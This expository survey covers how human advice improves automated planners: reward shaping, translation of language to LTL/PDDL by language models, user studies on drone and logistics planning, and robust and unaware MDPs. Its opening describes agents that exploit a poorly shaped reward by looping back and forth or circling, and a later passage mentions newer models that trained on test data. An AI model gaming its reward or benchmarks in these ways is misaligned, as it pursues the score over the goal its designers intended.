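Rewards for single steps are riskier because an agent can collect them repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a cyclist who loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 at the goal. Suppose a person tries to help by adding 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the cyclist can gain more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998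 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. The person assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

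F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole plan, the potentials of the states along the way cancel out. If the potential is 0 at the end of the task, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. In the bicycle example, a step forward would add 3 to the reward and a step back would subtract 3, so going back and forth would earn no bonus.

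For the same reason, shaping cannot repair a wrong objective. If someone gives the valley a potential of −50 and every other place 0, the vehicle loses 50 on entering the valley and gets 50 back on leaving it (with γ = 1). The short route still has a value of 90, so the planner still takes it. Ng and colleagues also prove that an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless more is known about the task. A person who wants to change the planner's best policy therefore needs an extra reward that is not based on a potential.

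Shaping helps programs that learn by trial and error and need guidance on where to look. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. A person can estimate that the goal is about d/0.8 steps away, where d is the distance in squares, and use minus that number as the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this has the same effect on learning as starting the program with those potentials as its initial values.

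The most thorough option is to correct the planning model. Once the valley model includes a 40% chance of fog, the planner can respond sensibly without further advice if the drone becomes cheaper or the long route pays more. But someone has to add the fog variable, its probability and its effect on every relevant action.

Language models can now do part of this work. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a PDDL model from a plain description and then revises it using feedback, which significantly improved the results. Some of the feedback consisted of landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must bring about at some point. Landmarks could be as effective as detailed feedback on whether particular plans worked. People without training in planning might be able to supply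 them, but the researchers have not yet tested this with users.

### Saying what to do or what must be true

A control instruction specifies the actions, as in "Send drone 1 to this cell, then take the photograph." A declarative instruction, such as "No photographs in the fog," specifies a property of the plan and leaves the actions to the planner. Singh and colleagues counted 32 control and 112 declarative responses from their participants, who used more declarative ones as they went on.

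The fog task illustrates the advantage of declarative instructions. When participants wrote their own plans, many sent a drone to a clear cell for the photograph and then three cells further to the site it had to visit. Most of their instructions to the planner only ruled out places to take the photograph, so the planner could choose a cell just one move from the site, whereas a control instruction would have preserved the detour. The automated plans scored 80.9 on average, against 79.7 for the participants' own.

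The same freedom can also lead to worse plans. In a task with a hostile vessel, the automated plans scored 70.7, compared with 73.8 for the participants' own plans, because the constraints did not control the drones as the participants had intended. Singh and colleagues believe that people would have corrected the constraints if they had seen the resulting plans.

Even a control instruction may constrain a plan less than it appears to. One participant wrote that drone 1 should move to a certain cell and photograph a target. The researchers encoded this using "sometime-after", which requires that if the drone is ever in that cell, it must have the photograph then or later. By Gerevini and Long's definition, a plan that never sends the drone to the cell also satisfies this condition, so the encoding does not require the move the participant asked for.

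### From ordinary language to formulas

In both studies the researchers translated the participants' words by hand. Kim and colleagues needed about three minutes per strategy, and 19 of the 72 strategies they collected were too vague to encode, including "try to make all trips continuous". An operator in the field would need an automatic translator, and many researchers have recently used language models for this.

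Bayat and colleagues tested five of them on 5,900 English statements of LTL formulas. They counted an answer as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Without examples in the prompt, success ranged from 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 68% for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of the formulas were far more complicated than anything an operator would say, with up to nine nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence made much less difference. Some apparent errors came from faulty English sentences. After people checked the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote the faulty ones, average success rose by 9 percentage points.

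A translator must also connect words to the variables of a particular model, which is harder. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract statements with instructions to a robot about coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% correctly. Planning was more reliable, as their software found a controller for the robot for 97% of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of these controllers met the specification.

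*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on requirements that depend heavily on context. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, got about 15% right with five examples in the prompt, and a system designed for the task got 28%. The general-purpose models most often failed by using variable names that did not match the context or did not exist.

Results are better when a sentence maps directly onto the logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements perfectly or almost perfectly given a few attempts at each. But they often reversed the if-then condition in one requirement.

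In the valley, such a mistake could cancel the whole value of the advice. Suppose the vehicle receives a perfectly reliable fog warning, and the dispatcher says, "If there is a warning, stay out of the valley." Under this rule, the vehicle takes the long route on foggy days and earns 82 on average. The reversed rule is "if the vehicle stays out of the valley, there must be a warning." It forbids the long route on clear days and allows either route in fog. Because the planner's model still contains no fog, the planner keeps taking the short route every day and earns 54, the same as without the advice. Checking the plan against the reversed rule would not reveal the mistake.

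Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how adding one-sentence constraints to problems about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house affected the finished plans. The same language models wrote the plan directly in some tests and, in others, translated the problem into a formal language for a conventional planner. With both methods, the constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%. Translation into PDDL 3 was less reliable than into an older version of PDDL without plan constraints, mainly because of syntax errors. Once the models could revise their code in response to error messages, the remaining mistakes were mostly about meaning.

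A program can detect bad syntax, but only the person who gave the advice can say whether a formula means what they intended. Favier, La and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, give that person several chances to catch a mistake:

1. A language model breaks the request into simpler statements, which the user can correct.
2. The model translates each statement into a hard constraint in PDDL 3, and a program checks the syntax.
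3. A different language model translates the constraint back into English, so the user can compare it with the original request.
4. A planner makes a plan that meets the constraints, and the user watches a simulation of it.

Bayat and colleagues also ask users to approve a back-translation, produced with fixed grammatical rules so that it follows the formula exactly. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way. In the valley example, the dispatcher would have to notice that "if there is a warning, the vehicle is not in the valley" had come back as "if the vehicle is not in the valley, there is a warning".

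## Two experiments in which people guided an automated planner

A person's constraint can improve a plan if the planning model is wrong or if the planner hasn't searched all the possible plans. Each of two experiments measured one of these effects. Singh and colleagues told people facts that the planner's model could not express, such as the fog over part of a surveillance area. Kim and colleagues gave people the same problem as the planner and no additional facts, so their advice could help only by improving the search.

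### Facts the planner did not have

Singh and colleagues recruited 24 people from defence science, government and other backgrounds, over half of whom had a qualification in computer science. Each acted as the operator of a team of drones in six surveillance tasks. The drones had to photograph every target (the targets were unidentified vessels), visit every asset at least once and sometimes deliver pallets. After a training task, each participant went through the same steps six times:

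1. The participant saw a baseline plan from an automated planner, drawn on a map.
2. The participant read an "intelligence update" with information that the planner's model left out.
3. The participant wrote a new plan that took the update into account.
4. The participant wrote down, in ordinary language, what they would tell the planner so that it would produce this plan.

The researchers then translated these instructions into soft constraints in LTL and ran the planner again. Participants had no time limit and typically finished in 30 to 40 minutes. They never saw the plans that resulted from their advice.

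To score the plans, the researchers built a second model, which the participants never saw either. A plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference it achieved and 10 for each preferred ordering it followed, such as identifying one target before another. It lost 1 point for each action. If an update gave the probability of a danger, the scoring model used that number, and otherwise it used 50%. A separate program searched for the plan with the highest expected return in the scoring model.

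The table gives the average returns for each task. The last two columns are calculations from the published returns.

| Task | Content of the update | Baseline plan | Plan with advice | Best plan | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fog in some cells, where photographs will probably fail | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 8.9 | 81% |
| 2 | One target is friendly, and another is hostile and has missiles that could destroy a drone | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 5.7 | 26% |
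| 3 | Headwinds will delay one drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 9.8 | 61% |
| 4 | One drone is out of service, and one target is friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 4.3 | 86% |
| 5 | Two drones are low on fuel and have different chances of reaching their targets | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 5.7 | 34% |
| 6 | The location of something that a drone must deliver is uncertain | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 6.9 | 69% |
| Total | | 399 | 440.3 | 480 | 41.3 | 51% |

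On average, advice raised the expected return by 10.2%. In total, the baseline plans fell 81 points short of the best plans, and the advice recovered 41.3 of those points, or about half. Of the 144 responses, 135 led to a better plan than the baseline, eight made no difference, and one led to a worse plan because the participant had misunderstood the update.

The participants' own plans help to explain what happened to the other half. They earned 442.2 points in total, almost the same as the 440.3 that the planner earned with the participants' advice. Most of the shortfall therefore arose before anyone translated the advice, because the participants had not found the best plans themselves.

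The two sets of plans differed significantly in only two tasks. The planner's freedom to find a shorter path raised its score by 1.2 points in the fog task and lowered it by 3.1 points in the hostile-vessel task. That loss explains only a small part of the poor result there, because the participants' own plans were already 13.2 points below the best plan.

Results also varied most in the hostile-vessel task. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 9 points between participants, compared with 2 in the fog task, so some people's advice helped far more than others'. Participants knew that the missiles could destroy a drone, but not how likely that was or how many points a photograph was worth. The right response depended on both numbers, which may be why results varied so much. When the update was that a drone was out of service, participants needed no such numbers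 to know that it couldn't be used, and most responses led to the best possible plan.

Six tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, and the low-fuel task complicates it, because participants there had estimates of each drone's chances but still closed only a third of the gap. Singh and colleagues suggest that the short training and small number of tasks may also have kept people from learning the details of the domain. Without a comparison group that had the full scoring model, it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from missing numbers and how much from ordinary planning mistakes.

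The 50% assumption has a large effect in the fog task, where participants read that photographs in the fog were "unlikely" to succeed. If the baseline plan takes one photograph in the fog and the plans with advice take none, lowering the chance of success to 10% would reduce the baseline score by another 8 points, to 64, and leave the other scores unchanged. The same advice would then produce a gain of 16.9 points (26%) instead of 8.9 (12%).

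Some of the gain may not have come from the updates. Each task also came with an ordered list of the operator's preferences, while the planner's model allowed objectives to be completed in any order. Participants could have earned points just by telling the planner the preferred order.

Translating the advice by hand took an average of 30 minutes for a set of six tasks. This is now easier to automate, at least for simple goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. But a goal describes only what should be true at the end of a plan. Much of the drone operators' advice concerned what happened during the plan, and such conditions have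 been harder for language models to translate.

### Strategies without new facts

Kim and colleagues recruited 36 people, each of whom worked on one problem about aircraft and one about satellites. Each problem came in three versions, and 12 people worked on each version:

- In the propositional version, the cost of a plan was simply its number of actions.
- The numerical version added quantities such as fuel.
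- The temporal version added durations and allowed actions to overlap.

Participants saw the problem as a map with tables of costs and constraints. They had 30 minutes to devise a strategy and write a plan that followed it. On average, they spent about 6 minutes on the strategy and 12 on the plan. They produced 72 strategies, and the researchers managed to encode 53 of them as soft constraints.

They then tested each strategy separately, giving the planner 30 minutes with it, and compared the results with those from 30 minutes of planning without help. They compared plans by their original costs, without the penalties for ignoring a strategy, so a strategy could score well only by leading the planner to a plan with a lower original cost.

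| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People's own plans | Published cost reduction from strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, propositional | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 1.7% |
| Aircraft, numerical | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 13.0% |
| Aircraft, temporal | 806 | 707 | 656 | 11.5% |
| Satellites, propositional | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | −2.5% |
| Satellites, numerical | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 15.9% |
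| Satellites, temporal | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 9.8% |

Costs fell significantly on the four numerical and temporal problems, by between 9.8% and 15.9%. The changes on the two propositional problems were not significant. The paper gives an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average for the four problems with significant gains. The average for all six is about 8%, counting only strategies clear enough to encode. If the other 19 strategies are counted as no improvement, the average falls to about 6%.

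On the propositional satellite problem, the planner's own plan already had the lowest possible cost, so advice could not improve it. Four of the ten strategies kept the cost at 43, and the average rose to 44.1. The increase was small because the planner could break a soft constraint if following it would add too much to the plan's cost.

The result for the propositional aircraft problem is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that advice made little difference on propositional problems because they are easier and planners already solve them reasonably well. But the shortest possible plan for this problem had 41 actions, and the planner's had 53, 29% more. People's own plans averaged 44.7 actions, yet their strategies shortened the planner's plan by less than one action. A planner that searches incompletely can miss better plans, but a hint helps only if it leads the planner to them.

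People's own plans had lower costs than the planner's plans with advice on five of the six problems. The difference was largest on the numerical aircraft problem, where people's plans had less than half the cost of the planner's. Matching them would have reduced the planner's cost by 10,341, but people's strategies reduced it by only 2,370, or 23% of that. The plans it made with advice contained 24% of the actions in the person's own plan, up from 12% without advice. Much of what people had worked out therefore never reached the planner, and anyone who needed a low-cost plan would have done better to use the person's plan directly.

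There are still reasons to ask people for a strategy instead of a plan. They can describe a strategy after a few minutes' thought, and it may also apply to other problems of the same kind. A strategy can also help when the person gets the details of the plan wrong. Six of the 72 handwritten plans were invalid, some probably because of arithmetic errors, but the strategies behind them still led the planner to better plans. A person who is worse than the planner at the whole task can therefore still improve its result.

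The participants may have been unusually good advisers. They were mostly students from the local campus, and the researchers offered a $25 prize for the lowest-cost plans. Robohub's *Researchers add a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms* (2017) quotes Julie Shah, one of the researchers, as saying that by choosing MIT students they were "basically choosing the world experts in problem solving". The experiment had only 12 people on each version and one problem of each type, so it can't show how the gains change with problem size. The researchers expect people to be less useful on very large problems, which may overwhelm them, and on small ones, which planners can solve alone.

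### Missing facts and incomplete search

The average improvements in the two experiments, 10.2% and about 8%, can't be compared directly because one is an increase in expected return, on a scale the researchers designed, and the other is a reduction in cost.

The gains also had different causes. The drone planner's model contained no fog, missiles or headwinds, and searching for longer would not have added them. Lack of time was probably not the planner's main problem, since it needed only about half a second for a typical baseline plan. In the aircraft and satellite problems, the planner's model was correct, because its rules and costs were also used to score the plans.

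Extra computing time can therefore replace the second kind of advice in principle, though the amount required may be impractical. Kim and colleagues also ran their planners for 60 and 120 minutes and found results consistent with those after 30. To measure how much computing time a person's guidance can replace, researchers need to run the same search with and without that guidance for much longer, as earlier work on routing and scheduling had done.

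### Guiding a search by hand

*Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000), the forerunner of these experiments, divided the work between a person and a very simple program. The program makes small changes to a plan and keeps those that improve it. It gets stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no small change can improve even though a very different plan would be better. The person's job is to notice this, move the search elsewhere and point it to promising areas.

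*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes how people do this in practice. The user sees the current plan on a screen and assigns each part, such as a customer on a delivery route, high, medium or low mobility. The program can make only changes that start from a high-mobility part and don't affect any low-mobility part. In one example, a program has to put seven items in order, which it could do in 5,040 ways. If the user gives one item low mobility and two others medium mobility, the program has only 12 orders to search. The user can also change the plan by hand, stop the search or return to an earlier plan.

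Anderson and colleagues applied the method to routing delivery vehicles that have limited capacity and must reach customers within certain times. The aim was to serve every customer with as few vehicles as possible. On a set of standard problems, 90 minutes of automatic preparation and 90 minutes of guided search produced plans that needed 11.88 vehicles on average. The same program running alone for 20 hours produced plans that needed 12.06, and the best known plans needed 11.5. Guidance therefore closed about a third of the gap between the unguided and best known plans, in less than a sixth of the time.

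A later experiment tested whether people still help when the program is better. Four students trained on the system for two to four hours, then guided two kinds of search on two problems. The problems were planning a delivery route and rearranging a diagram so that fewer of its lines crossed. A greedy search accepts any change that improves the plan. A tabu search also accepts changes that make the plan worse and temporarily forbids undoing them, so it can leave a local optimum without a person's help. The table shows how long, on average, each search had to run alone to match what it achieved in 10 minutes with a person guiding it.

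| Problem | Greedy search | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery route | More than 150 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Line crossings | 135 minutes | 79 minutes |

Guidance helped the better program, tabu search, less than it helped greedy search, because tabu search could already do part of the person's job. Running alone, tabu search needed less than half an hour to match 10 minutes of guided greedy search. But people could still save it about an hour of computing. Their advantage shrank or disappeared when the unguided search had far more time. On the delivery problem, 10 minutes of guided tabu search beat 10 minutes of unguided search in 16 of 20 trials, but it beat 150 minutes of unguided search in only 4. On the line-crossing problem, guided search still won as often as it lost against 150 minutes of unguided search, though its losses were larger than its wins.

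How much people helped also depended on whether they could see what was wrong with a solution. In a problem about packing rectangles into a strip, users could spot well-packed areas and tell the program to work on the rest. In about 15 minutes, they improved on the program's best result from two hours of computation by 1% of the optimal height, although they knew the target in advance. In a simplified protein-folding problem, users found it difficult to guide the search at all. But while trying to make manual changes less tedious, the researchers invented a new kind of move. Once they had built it into the automatic search, the program found better solutions than any then known for the three longest test problems, without further human help.

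### What stronger planners leave to people

Planners have improved greatly since these experiments. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner solved 234. Language models might therefore need fewer hints now. However, these tests counted any valid plan as a success, regardless of its cost, and included no numerical or temporal problems. Kim and colleagues measured plan cost and found their significant gains on numerical and temporal problems.

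*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly whether people still know better than a machine where to look. It compares language models with human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. The participant, either a person or a model, describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the participant then decides what to try next. All participants use the same coding agent, so the test measures their choice of experiments separately from their programming skill. Each has at most 40 hours on a single processor of the type used to train AI systems.

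The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

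In these tasks, a researcher has to run an experiment to learn how well an idea works, and each result can change what is worth trying next. The aircraft planner, by contrast, had all the rules and could calculate the exact cost of any plan from its model. The best possible score on these tasks is also unknown, so no one can calculate what share of the gap a researcher closed. Most importantly, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and the models received no advice from the experts. The study therefore compares experts and models working separately and doesn't measure how much an expert's advice would improve a model's results.

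A model that chooses better than the best expert will probably gain less from a typical expert's ideas, but it may still gain from particular ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. In the attempts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An expert who pointed this out might keep the model from pursuing improvements that were only noise, even if the model's other choices were better than the expert's.

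The models also did worse with less information about the goal. In four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method and the scores on validation data, which normally show how well an attempt is working. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models tested, but with so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so it is unclear how much they would have lost. Still, the result is consistent with the two sources of gain being separate, so a model that needs little help with the search may still benefit from someone who knows what the result should achieve.

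In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of advice on agents that had 10 hours to improve a small language model by training it further. Once the agents had begun, they hardly ever changed their overall strategy, such as by switching from training on worked examples to reinforcement learning. They did so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%), and otherwise adjusted details.

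For each of three benchmarks, the researchers restarted a completed run by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 from a point partway through. They told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy and gave it the same amount of time that had remained at that point in the original run. The agent scored higher than in the original run on all three benchmarks, with the largest gain, 17.44 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, without naming another, it chose to keep its strategy every time.

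The timing and form of the advice also mattered. In one test, a human reviewer approved or changed the strategy before training began. The agent adopted the reviewer's choice, but then stuck to it as firmly as it usually stuck to its own. In another test, a second agent evaluated the results and suggested improvements. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. It changed strategy only when a person told it to.

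These results show that a better strategy was available, but the gains are probably larger than an ordinary adviser would achieve. The researchers chose both when to intervene and which alternative strategy to use, and they tested only one run per benchmark. Independent runs by the same agent on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so chance could explain part of the largest gain.

Opus 4.6 is also an older model. Lim and colleagues chose it because newer ones gave less consistent results or trained on the test data. Newer models seem to get stuck less often. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. A person's instruction can add less when the agent keeps finding improvements by itself.

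## Knowing a danger without knowing its probability

People who warn a planner about a danger often can't say how likely it is, as with the missiles in the drone study. The warning can still be useful, because the choice between two plans usually depends only on whether the probability is above or below a certain value.

### The break-even probability

If fog fills the valley with probability p, the short route returns 90(1 − p) on average and the long route returns 70. The two are equal when

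p = (90 − 70) / 90 = 2/9, or about 22%.

Avoiding the valley raises the return if the probability of fog is above this break-even point and lowers it if the probability is below. A dispatcher who is sure that fog comes at least every third day, or sure that it hardly ever comes, can decide without estimating its probability.

Avoiding the valley gains 90p − 20 points, where p is the fraction of days with fog. When fog comes on 40% of days, this is the 16-point gain from the earlier example. When it comes on 10% of days, avoiding the valley lowers the return by 11 points, from 81 to 70, even though the warning is still true. The break-even fog rate is about 22%. Avoiding the valley loses 2 points if the rate is 20% and gains 2.5 if it is 25%, so a dispatcher who cannot tell these two rates apart has little to lose by guessing.

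The break-even probability depends on the payoffs. If fog only slows the vehicle down, so that the short route still returns 50, it rises to 20/40, or 50%. If fog causes a crash that loses 500 points, it falls to 20/590, or about 3%. Fog on one day in ten is then a good reason to avoid the valley, although it wasn't with the original payoffs. Someone therefore has to know how bad the danger is, even if its exact probability is unknown.

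### Two rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the dispatcher can say only that the chance of fog is somewhere between 0 and 30%. The break-even point lies inside this range, so either route could be better. Two common rules for such cases are:

- The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose lowest expected return, over all the probabilities in the range, is highest.
- Minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest. The shortfall, or regret, compares each plan with the one that would have been best had the planner known the probability.

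| Route | Return if fog never comes | Return if fog comes on 30% of days | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 63 | 63 | 7 |
| Long | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

The worst-case rule takes the long route, because its lowest expected return is 70 and the short route's is 63. Minimax regret takes the short route, which can fall at most 7 points behind the long route, while the long route can fall 20 points behind the short one. Both rules average over good and bad days, so the "worst case" is the worst possible probability of a bad day rather than a bad day itself, when the short route returns nothing.

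In this example, the worst-case rule amounts to assuming the probability is at the top of the range, and minimax regret amounts to assuming it is in the middle. If the range starts at 0, the worst-case rule rejects the valley route when the top exceeds 22%, and minimax regret rejects it when the top exceeds 44%. If the dispatcher gives no range, both rules choose the long route.

An upper limit can therefore be useful even if it is far from exact. If fog really comes on 10% of days, telling a minimax-regret planner "at most 30%" raises its return from 70 to 81, but telling a worst-case planner the same thing doesn't change what it does. If fog comes on 30% of days, however, the minimax-regret planner earns 63 and would have earned more by staying out of the valley. The worst-case rule suits an owner who needs a guaranteed return, and minimax regret suits one who also minds missing out on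 a good route.

### Worst cases over several steps

In a longer task, the planner may have a range of probabilities for every action in every state. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 how to apply the worst-case rule to such tasks, which researchers call robust Markov decision processes. For each state s and action a, the planner has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. It looks for values v that satisfy

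v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The inner minimum finds the most damaging probabilities for an action, and the outer maximum picks the action that does best against them. The planner can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side again and again. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the values settle down. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the maximum.

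This works because the worst probabilities in the equation are found separately for each state and action. Doing so assumes that they can all take their worst values at once, a condition called rectangularity. Without some such condition, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

The assumption can also discard what a person knows. Suppose the vehicle makes two deliveries a day, the second through another valley with the same payoffs. The dispatcher knows that fog settles in exactly one of the valleys on 30% of days and in neither on the rest, but not how the foggy days are split between the two. Taking both short routes then returns 153 on average, whatever the split, because every foggy day spoils exactly one delivery. A planner that treats the valleys independently allows for fog on 30% of days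 in each. It values the two short routes at 63 + 63 = 126, so it takes both long routes and earns 140. That is 13 points less than the short routes would return, because the planner allowed for twice as much fog as the dispatcher said was possible.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows another loss. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random each time, which secures half the possible reward. A policy with a memory can choose at random once, see whether it gets a reward, and choose correctly from then on. But if the planner treats the two actions as independent, it must allow for the possibility that neither leads to a reward. Every policy then has a guaranteed return of zero, so the planner has no reason to prefer one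 that learns.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) reviews several ways to make such plans less cautious. One is to limit how many probabilities can differ from their expected values, since many are unlikely to do so at once. Another is to give the planner a list of complete models, such as one for each way of splitting the foggy days between the valleys. Such a list preserves the dispatcher's knowledge, but it rules out the step-by-step calculation above and makes the problem much harder to solve.

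Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that calculations of this kind work in general only if the probabilities are independent from one state to another. Such calculations can allow links between the actions available in one state, but not between the two valleys. An earlier model, in which a few shared factors determine many of the probabilities, can work if rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that it then gives the same worst-case returns as a model with independence, so it is no less cautious.

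Minimax regret also extends to longer tasks. A policy's regret is the largest gap, in any candidate model, between its performance and that of the best policy for that model. Rigter argues that minimizing this regret is less conservative than the worst-case rule because the policy has to be nearly optimal in every model, not just acceptable in the worst one. But the exact method he describes for uncertain transition probabilities is too slow for large problems, and his own method is an approximation.

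### Dangers missing from the model

A planner can't use a range of probabilities for a danger if its model has no variable for that danger. The planner may also lack the action that would deal with the danger, such as switching on a fog lamp.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study agents that know they may be missing some actions. They add a special "explore" action, which has some chance of revealing a new one. In their example, an agent has one known action and knows that exactly one better action exists. It even knows what that action would pay, but not what it is. The chance of discovering it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The chance that the agent still hasn't found it after t attempts is

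(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which never falls to one half, however long the agent explores. If the known action pays 50 and the hidden one pays 100, exploring can't raise the expected average reward above 75. A person who names the hidden action raises it to 100.

Exploration works better if the chance of discovery shrinks more slowly from one attempt to the next. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of still missing the action after t attempts is 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero. Halpern and colleagues prove that, provided no single attempt is certain to succeed, an agent can learn to act almost optimally if and only if the chances of discovery add up to infinity. They say exploration can work for learning to fly a helicopter, because an agent can try a finite set of controls at random. A person's hint matters most when the agent has no such finite set to try.

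Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, describe how an agent can also discover missing variables, using an expert's corrections. In the valley, their method would work like this:

1. One day the vehicle takes the short route, and the expert says that the long route would have been better. The expert speaks up only if the agent has been doing badly and some time has passed since the last correction.
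2. The agent applies this advice to every situation that looks the same to it. Since it can't see fog, it starts taking the long route every day.
3. On a later day, the expert says that the short route would have been better.
4. The two corrections now conflict, because the agent sees no difference between the two days. It concludes that it is missing a variable and asks which one had different values on those days.
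5. The expert answers "fog". The agent adds fog to its model, keeps much of what it had already learned, and observes from then on how often fog occurs and what it does.

The expert never has to state a probability. The agent asks a similar question if two situations that look the same bring different rewards.

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two simulated problems. In the larger one, an agent had to shape, paint and connect parts in a factory. The full problem had 14 variables and 14 actions, but the agent started with one variable and four actions, and with connecting the parts as its only goal. It still learned to act optimally, and did so faster than an agent that restarted learning after every discovery. In the smaller problem, a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. When the expert tolerated larger mistakes, the robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella,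 but this made little difference to its reward. In both problems, the expert was a program that had complete knowledge and never made mistakes. A person with partial knowledge might not know which variable explained two conflicting corrections.

An agent can also learn where its model is likely to fail without learning why. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls a situation a blind spot if the agent's usual action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. The paper assumes that blind spots are related to things the agent can observe. For instance, a self-driving car that has no concept of an ambulance may still notice the vehicle's unusual size or colour. The agent learns to predict its blind spots from limited examples and asks for help when it expects to be in one.

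One test used a version of the game FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The agent trained in a version that rewarded flying high. In the "real" version, the agent lost 100 points for flying high near copper pipes, but it couldn't see what the pipes were made of. A program with access to the best policy stood in for the human teacher. A strict teacher accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to more serious mistakes.

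| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward, strict teacher | Steps on which it asked | Reward, lenient teacher | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections while it acted | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Watching demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then a review of its own choices | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
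| Always asked | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With corrections from the lenient teacher, the agent asked on 14% of steps and closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Demonstrations followed by a review gave the agent more information than demonstrations alone, but with the lenient teacher the agent did worse than if it had never asked. In the demonstrations, the teacher flew low from the start, so it never came near the danger. In the review, it judged flying high at the start acceptable, so the agent flew high without asking and reached places that no demonstration had covered. A teacher who knows how to avoid a danger may therefore teach an agent very little about what the danger looks like.

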